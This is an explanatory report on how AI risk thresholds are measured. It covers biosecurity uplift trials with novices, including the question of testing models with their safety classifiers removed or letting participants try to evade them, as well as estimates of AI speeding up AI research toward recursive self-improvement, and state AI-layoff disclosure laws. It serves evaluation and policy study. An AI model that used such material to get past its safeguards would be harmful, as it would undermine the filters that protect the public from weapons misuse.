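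One reason to expect more uplift was that the models did well on their own. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote that benchmark's precise questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Even on the computer tasks, novices with LLMs often scored lower than the LLMs did alone, so they failed to use some of the models' ability.

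Laboratory work also requires skills that text conveys poorly, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to think the models helped them less, while people without LLMs came to think the models would have helped them more.

Lack of manual skill was only part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. In the original data, 56 people in the model group appeared to have chosen the right materials and only 12 had succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had ended up with an approach that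 could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded, about twice the rate the original data implied.

The LLMs often gave wrong advice at the planning stage, where one would expect them to be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect newer models to show more uplift. This forecast is plausible, but the 29 people who found a workable approach may have been more capable than the rest, so others given better advice might not succeed at the same rate.

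The baseline explains some of the gap as well. In the one set of computer problems where LLMs gave no advantage, the researchers had given every participant a scientific paper describing the system. People without LLMs scored 58% and people with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is a large part of what LLMs offer. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this set, so the comparison only suggests that giving the control group a single document might change measured uplift a great deal.

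Finally, the standard for success was stricter in the laboratory than on written tests. A novice who answers one question in six correctly has made progress on a test, but in the laboratory, failing any one of three tasks meant failing overall. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory work should not be compared directly. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure.

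### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how often the control group succeeds. When few participants succeed, with or without a model, the comparison depends on those few people.

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference they expected, which was 19% succeeding with the internet and 40% with LLMs. The actual success rate was 6.6%. At that rate, they calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

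The standard formula gives the size a new trial would need. Let p₁ be the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect makes the trial roughly four times as large. With p₁ at 6.6%, the formula gives these sizes:

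| True effect of the model | Success rate with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | About 1,090 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | About 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | About 100 |

Detecting a doubling would therefore take about 640 people in all, more than four times as many as took part. A developer would need a larger trial to show that its model does not double novices' success than a critic would need to show that it does. If the model had no effect, the developer would need roughly 460 people per group, or 920 in all, for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval for the relative risk fell below 2.

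Researchers need fewer participants if they choose an easier task. If 30% of the control group succeeded, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But an easier task is usually further from what an attacker would have to do. Scoring partial progress also helps, but researchers then have to decide how much a half-finished procedure adds to the danger.

Many published trials are far smaller than this. The AI company Reflection reported one in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Twenty participants wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, some with Reflection's model Beam and some with Kimi K3, a model already available. Scorers checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and one participant's unusual score strongly affected the averages. Reflection concluded that "neither model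 offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors."

That conclusion does not follow, because comparing two models can show whether one is more helpful than the other, but not whether both are much more helpful than a search engine. With 20 people, finding no significant difference is weak evidence even that the two models are similar. Reflection acknowledges that its estimates are uncertain and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

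Finding people able to run the Active Site trial was harder than funding it. The trial took four staff more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For comparison, Righetti estimates that one leading biology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Most of the trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model once the participants are in place is fairly cheap.

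### Standing in for an attacker

Even a trial with thousands of participants would measure only how well volunteers do at a substitute task, because it would be unethical to ask them to build a weapon. The laboratory trial therefore used a harmless virus that is generally easier to make than influenza. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some steps and let people attempt the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain supplies unnoticed and make each step work with the next.

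These simplifications probably raised success rates in both groups, but they could have either raised or lowered the measured uplift. The trial missed a benefit if models are good at helping people find suppliers, but overstated the models' importance if they don't help with the hardest real steps. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed thought success at the substitute tasks would correlate with the ability to construct an influenza virus, which supports using the tasks as a rough indicator.

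In the same survey, forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that the success rates in a future trial were 25% with LLMs and 5% without. They expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak. The relative risk measured in a trial is therefore a poor substitute for the relative risk of harm, because an outbreak also depends on how many people try, what they intend and whether anyone stops them. These estimates are opinions, but a regulator who wanted to set an uplift threshold by its effect on deaths would need some estimate of this kind.

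The volunteers' skill with AI also matters. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model to diagnose it. Someone who spent months learning to use the models could gain more than these volunteers did. But volunteers who used LLMs more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so it is far from certain that more practice would have changed the result. In its post, METR leaves open whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

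Researchers also have to choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Their trial therefore measured what the models could contribute to someone who had got past those filters. That is the right test for deciding whether a model needs safeguards. To find out how much danger the released product adds, researchers should leave the safeguards on and let participants try to get around them. For an open-weight model, the two tests measure close to the same thing, because users can often remove the safeguards themselves.

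The novices in the computer-based trial faced whatever safeguards their models had, and 89.6% of those with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hindered anyone. But some of these novices may never have made a request that the model would refuse. Safeguards have also changed since 2025, so a regulator would need to repeat the test for each product.

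### Results that arrive after the model

The last laboratory session took place on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared on February 18, 2026. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. By publication, Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models than any the participants had used. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of the worst that current models could do.

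Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so an eight-week trial of every model isn't practical. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker benchmark tests for the models released between them. Each trial would check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide to what people can do. If a trial found a dangerous effect, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

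This plan works only if the release can be reversed, which rules out open-weight models. It also assumes that a few months of higher risk are tolerable. Righetti therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

Better benchmarks could make the interim tests more informative. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced one with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Using raw data addresses one cause of the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results. But the new benchmark still tests the model without a person, so it can't measure uplift.

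### Novices or experts

Some critics object that trials of novices study the wrong people. A beginner needs help with almost everything, while a trained biologist might lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. On this view, models would probably make experts dangerous first, so a trial of novices would detect the problem late.

In early 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised answer accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic reported that doctoral-level biologists did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Both trials used written answers, so they don't show whether experts would gain as much in laboratory work.

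One reply is that many existing triggers concern novices. OpenAI's "High" threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both refer to people with basic technical backgrounds, so a trial of beginners tests those rules as written. There are also far more novices than experts. Suppose a model raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from 1% to 3% and that of 20 experts from 40% to 50%. The novices would have 20 more successes and the experts only 2 more, although the experts' success rate rose by more percentage points. The experts could still be more dangerous if they attempt something much deadlier.

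Relative risk can also mislead when researchers compare groups. In that example, it is 3 for the novices and only 1.25 for the experts, because the experts were already fairly likely to succeed. The biosecurity review makes the same point about governments, which may gain little in relative terms but do more with a small improvement because they have specialists and advanced laboratories. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

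Recent trial designs have begun to account for differences in participants' skill. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial of 157 people, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had AI tools and half did not, and the researchers sorted participants into skill tiers to see who gained the most. But the trial concerned less skilled attackers, so even its top tier would not represent a government's hackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets both a minimum and a maximum level of education or experience for participants. The maximum keeps a few hidden experts from making the novices look more capable than they are.

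Trials of experts remain much harder to run. Specialists are scarce and expensive, and splitting them into tiers makes each group smaller, which lowers statistical power. For established procedures, scorers can check whether a sample meets a known standard, but for new research they first have to decide what would count as success. The work also needs stricter oversight, because a successful participant might discover something dangerous. Directly testing Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would raise all these problems. It would mean comparing well-funded teams that have a model with teams that have a world-leading specialist, and the threshold applies only where such specialists are few.

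## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

A biology trial can compare people who have a model with people who don't, but Anthropic has no comparison group doing the same research without AI. To judge whether AI is speeding up its work, the company has to compare its current pace with its past pace, or with a guess about what the pace would have been without AI. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The most detailed outside estimate put the company's pace at about twice the earlier rate, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Most of the evidence on how much of the increase was due to AI is not public.

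### What Anthropic's threshold requires

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for the models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost. The other, "dramatic acceleration", has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The doubling must hold against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI helped much.
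2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

Anthropic singles out AI research because faster progress there could bring on all the other dangers in its policy very quickly.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together act like a ninefold increase in compute. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), because gains from successive years multiply.

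Applying the threshold therefore requires estimating both the speed-up, which is the current rate of progress divided by the earlier one, and AI's share of that speed-up. The policy requires the speed-up to be at least 2, but AI's share only has to be plausibly substantial.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could have meant doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate, and compared this only with the rate expected without AI. In July, it added the comparison with the historical record.

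That addition can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year. Good ideas are now harder to find, so the rate would drop to 5 points without AI, but with AI it stays at 10. This meets the threshold under the April wording, because AI has doubled the rate of progress, but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says that it wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect acceleration.

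The April version used only a counterfactual trigger, and the July version adds an outcome trigger. Both conditions must now be met, so the threshold is harder to reach, although the company can at least look up the historical rate. Under the July version, if a temporary chip shortage were holding progress back, AI could double the underlying pace without meeting the threshold, and progress would then speed up all at once when the shortage ended.

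### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The fullest attempt to measure the speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to the end of October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

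METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link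 the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its results are not comparable with Epoch's own.

METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
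| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. The second row shows that reasonable changes to the method matter at least as much. Both ranges include 2, so neither is enough to tell whether progress had doubled.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so comparing them would hide some of Anthropic's real progress. The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 also depends on whether "AI aggregate capabilities" in the threshold means Anthropic's capabilities or the whole industry's, which the threshold doesn't specify.

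An industry-wide measure could also mislead, because total growth can speed up even if no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of the total.

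The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived and otherwise no change in pace. Adding more recent models, including internal ones, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the one-jump explanation much harder to defend. A regulator without access to internal models might therefore have found no lasting acceleration.

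Even with full access, a general index can miss the skills that matter most for research. By July, Anthropic was using an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored only 1.5 index points above Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

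Many older tests are also so easy that they no longer register further gains. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had reached that point by August. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

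### AI's share of the speed-up

METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it is substantially uncertain about this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% figure matters because the threshold requires progress to be double both the historical rate and the rate expected without AI. Suppose the historical rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, it added 0.72, and the rate without AI would have been 1.18. The current rate is then 1.9 times the historical rate but only about 1.6 times the rate expected without AI. With the same 80% share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical rate to be double the rate expected without AI. That is within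 METR's interval, but near the top.

On this strict reading, the central estimate falls short of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra compares the new pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much and treats 1.9 as roughly double. The disagreement comes partly from the policy's wording, so better data alone would not settle it.

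Readers can't check the 80% figure themselves. Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed it to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up rival companies, which is a reasonable concern. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but according to Cotra, its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted.

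The missing evidence may not settle the question either. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Still, the redactions affect the counterfactual part of the test most, so the public can see how METR arrived at 1.9 but has to take AI's share largely on trust.

### How the threshold came to be met

For months, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed this kind of threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but acknowledged that this decision required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A risk report from the same month relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because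 of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and covered the company's models as of July 15. It said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". On November 5, METR published a critique of this claim alongside its main assessment, titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Using private figures, it calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97.

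Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the interval around METR's main estimate is more than one point wide, so a gap of 0.03 is not meaningful. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.2, so people who read only the public report could not tell how close the figure was to 2. Publishing the estimate with its interval would have let them see both how close it was and how uncertain.

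In the same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it declared the threshold met. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows either basis. Because it relied on a forecast, Anthropic did not have to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to 2.

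If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic redacts its risk report so heavily that readers can't judge the conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. For a model below the threshold, Anthropic has to commission a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, which the trust had not done as of the August report. The stronger check on Anthropic's evidence therefore applies only after Anthropic has concluded that the threshold is met.

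### Why a 12-fold speed-up can produce a doubling

Anthropic staff have informally reported that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, according to Cotra. Cotra uses a simple model to show how this can be consistent with a company progressing only twice as fast, since progress depends on more than researchers' work.

The first step separates algorithms from compute. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, each improves threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress therefore has to be three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

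The second step separates researchers' labor from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labor, because progress scales with the square root of labor. Researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments to finish.

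Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps 10 times, close to the figure the staff give. She describes this as each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, which is different from having nine extra colleagues to coordinate.

The calculation can also start from the increase in labor. Leaving out the exhaustion of easy ideas, a 12-fold increase makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. This result depends heavily on the exponent that sets how much labor matters, which Cotra assumed to be 0.5 for simplicity. With an exponent of 0.3, the same increase in labor would make overall progress only 1.6 times as fast, and with 0.7, 3.3 times as fast. Her model therefore shows only that the two figures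 can both be true.

In the model, if AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. That doubling would still have met the threshold under the looser reading of the February wording, which is why the April clarification mattered.

### Self-reports and the loss of a control group

Measures of output do not translate easily into research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all share his view, reasons that if an engineer used to spend half the day coding and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding could only double the code produced. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that AI has sped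 up the rest of the work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code that would not have been worth writing before.

Staff have a poor record of estimating their own productivity. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Beforehand, they had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

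The developers were using models from early 2025, so that result is out of date as a measure of the tools, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is still relevant. They believed a task took 0.80 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were off by the same factor, their 12-fold speed-up would really be eightfold, which is still within Cotra's initial range of four to nine. But nobody knows whether the error stays the same when the speed-up is this large.

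METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published the new data in February (METR 2026), but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The estimated time savings were 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

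Random assignment makes a comparison fair only for the tasks that enter the trial. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If the developer submits only the second five, the trial will show no effect. The most enthusiastic AI users are also the most likely not to join the trial. Both kinds of selection probably made AI look less useful than it was, and the bias grows as AI improves, because developers lose more by working without it.

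Anthropic could try to create a control group by ordering some teams to work without AI. This would slow down a company that is racing its competitors, and the control group would still benefit from code, data and research ideas AI had produced elsewhere in the company. Giving some teams last year's model would be more practical, but it would only measure the gain from one model to the next. Like any rolling baseline, it would leave out the help AI was already providing. The only other no-AI baseline is the company's own past, which differs from the present in staff, chips and the difficulty of the remaining problems.

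### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also uses the past as its baseline, with two thresholds for AI self-improvement that are both fixed to 2024. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. This faster pace would have to last for several months.

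Cotra's model can put these thresholds roughly on the same scale as Anthropic's. The table assumes that an assistant doubles a researcher's output, that compute keeps growing at its old rate, and that compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress.

| Threshold | What the company specifies | Researcher speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | One capable assistant per researcher | 2 | 1.2 |
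| Anthropic | Overall progress doubles | 9 | 2 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model generation takes a fifth of the time | 81 | 5 |

On these assumptions, a company could pass OpenAI's High threshold long before Anthropic's, but would have to go far beyond Anthropic's to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI must strengthen security at High and halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

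OpenAI's thresholds raise the same attribution problem as Anthropic's. A new generation of models might take a fifth of the time it took in 2024 because the company has bought many more chips since then, and OpenAI's framework has no method for separating that effect from the model's. The High threshold is even harder to test because it requires estimating how much each researcher would have done in 2024 with an assistant they didn't have.

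Requiring several months of evidence makes a false alarm less likely, but it also delays the response. In OpenAI's example, the faster pace means a new generation every four weeks, so if OpenAI waited three months to confirm it, the company could produce about three more generations before the duty to halt took effect. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could apply sooner because OpenAI would not have to wait for the acceleration itself.

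## Rules keyed to jobs replaced by AI

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers whether automation contributed to their mass layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none reported that it had. Yet in the first eleven months of 2025, employers across the country publicly blamed AI for more than 54,000 job cuts. California, Connecticut and members of Congress have since written their own versions of New York's question, while other lawmakers would avoid the question by tying help for workers to the unemployment rate. An earlier US program for people who lost their jobs to imports also tried to trace layoffs to one cause, and the result depended partly on which official handled the case.

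### New York's checkbox

New York added a question about automation to a form that employers already had to file. The state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. It covers private businesses with 50 or more full-time employees in the state, according to Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul directed the state's labor department to collect more data from these notices, and two months later the department added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation."

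The companies that left it blank included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) lists the reasons employers gave instead, such as economic conditions, bankruptcy, relocation, the end of a contract or the sale of the business. Giella (2026) still cited the first-year record in December 2026, in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

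Even if every company answered truthfully, zero out of 160 would be statistically consistent with automation playing a part in up to about 2% of mass layoffs. But public announcements suggest a higher figure. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose figures Giella reports, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total. That was up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The two records aren't directly comparable, because Challenger counts jobs nationwide and New York counts companies in one state, and a few very large layoffs could account for much of Challenger's total. Still, it would be surprising if none of those layoffs had reached New York.

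Employers may leave the box blank partly because they think answering is optional, since the legislature never amended the WARN Act to include the question. The National Law Review adds that they may not know what counts as automation, or whether it has to be the only reason for the layoffs. Companies also have motives for not answering. A more lenient causal test would probably not help, because "contributed" is already about as lenient as possible and would arguably cover automation that eliminated one job in a hundred.

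The New York State Senate's *artificial intelligence workforce impact transparency act* (2026), or S8928, would give the question a firmer legal basis. The bill went to the Labor Committee in January. Employers would have to state whether layoffs resulted "in whole or in part" from AI or automation that had replaced workers or materially altered their duties. They would also estimate the share of positions affected, but only "to the extent known", which gives them little reason to find out. The bill's most useful addition may be a two-year program to check whether employers comply and whether their data are accurate.

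In June 2026, the legislature passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, how many jobs it had created, and how many positions they had chosen not to refill because of it. In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

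Senator George Borrello, who voted against the act, objected to its fine of $500 a day for companies that don't report, and doubted that they could know what to report. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) quotes his example of a business owner who uses ChatGPT to produce an advertisement instead of hiring someone. Nobody loses a job in that example, and there may never have been a vacancy. An employer can count the jobs it decided not to refill, but it has no record of a job that would have existed only without ChatGPT, even though the worker who would have filled it is equally without a job.

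### How much AI has to have contributed

Other states and members of Congress have chosen different words for the link between AI and a layoff.

| Rule | Status | Required link |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's layoff notices | In force since October 2026 | "Related to" the employer's use of AI or another technological change |
| New York's form | In use since March 2025 | Automation contributed |
| New York's S8928 | Introduced in January 2026 | Resulted "in whole or in part" from AI or automation |
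| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026 | Caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or automation |
| Hawley and Warner's federal bill | Introduced in November 2025 | "Substantially due to" AI |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Introduced in Congress | AI was a "substantial factor" |

Suppose a company installs a customer-service chatbot just before a recession and then lays off 100 people. The recession alone would have led it to lay off 70 of them, and the chatbot alone would have led it to lay off 40. These figures add up to 110 because 10 people are in both groups. Without the chatbot, 30 of the 100 would still have their jobs.

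The company should tick New York's box, since automation clearly contributed. It could deny that AI caused the layoffs "in whole". People could disagree about whether 30 jobs in 100 make AI a "substantial" cause. If the company also had to estimate the percentage of jobs lost to AI, it could defend either 30%, the share that would have survived without the chatbot, or 40%, the share that the chatbot alone would have eliminated. In practice, both figures would be guesses, because the company wouldn't know that it would have cut 70 jobs without the chatbot or that the chatbot alone would have eliminated 40.

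California's legislature tried several of these tests before settling on one. An early draft of SB 951 covered jobs eliminated "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. It required 90 days' notice if the cuts affected 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, whichever was less. By June 2026, the draft covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers "caused in whole" by such technology, according to an attorney's analysis for Thomson Reuters (2026). Almost any employer could have avoided being covered by that version by citing one other reason for the layoffs, such as slow sales.

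The final law has a broader causal test but much lighter duties. The drafts that CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) summarizes would have given displaced workers at larger companies the first chance at other jobs with the same employer, and protected them from dismissal without good cause during the notice period. The final law dropped both rights. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) instead requires employers to add details to a notice they already have to give. They must head it "This notice is for a technology displacement" and list the number and type of jobs lost, the work that the technology will take over and the kind of system involved. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that the law does not change the notice period, the penalties or the size of layoff covered.

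An employer's judgment about AI therefore affects only the content of the notice, so a mistake deprives workers and the state of information but not money. The same wording would matter much more under New York's proposed automation displacement protection act. According to the National Law Review, the act would also cover job losses caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation, but it would give affected workers 90 days of continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining program. Employers that willfully broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day. A court would then have to decide what "substantial" means.

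The period over which a rule counts job losses also affects which ones it covers. California counts layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days, so a company that replaces 20 people a month may never have to file. New York's proposal would count losses over 12 months, which would catch gradual replacement but make the causes harder to separate, because more changes at a company in a year than in a month.

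Neither approach covers jobs that a company stops offering. An earlier version of SB 951 would have required employers to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final law instead requires a state study of AI and hiring, due by January 2028, which may recommend such a notice.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would cover more of these cases. It would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on layoffs, new hires, unfilled positions and retraining "substantially due to" AI, and the Labor Department could extend the duty to large private companies. Including hires would let the department estimate AI's net effect. For example, a company that replaced 200 clerks and hired 50 people to run the new system would report both numbers.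 The bill doesn't define "substantially" and sets no penalty for an inaccurate report.

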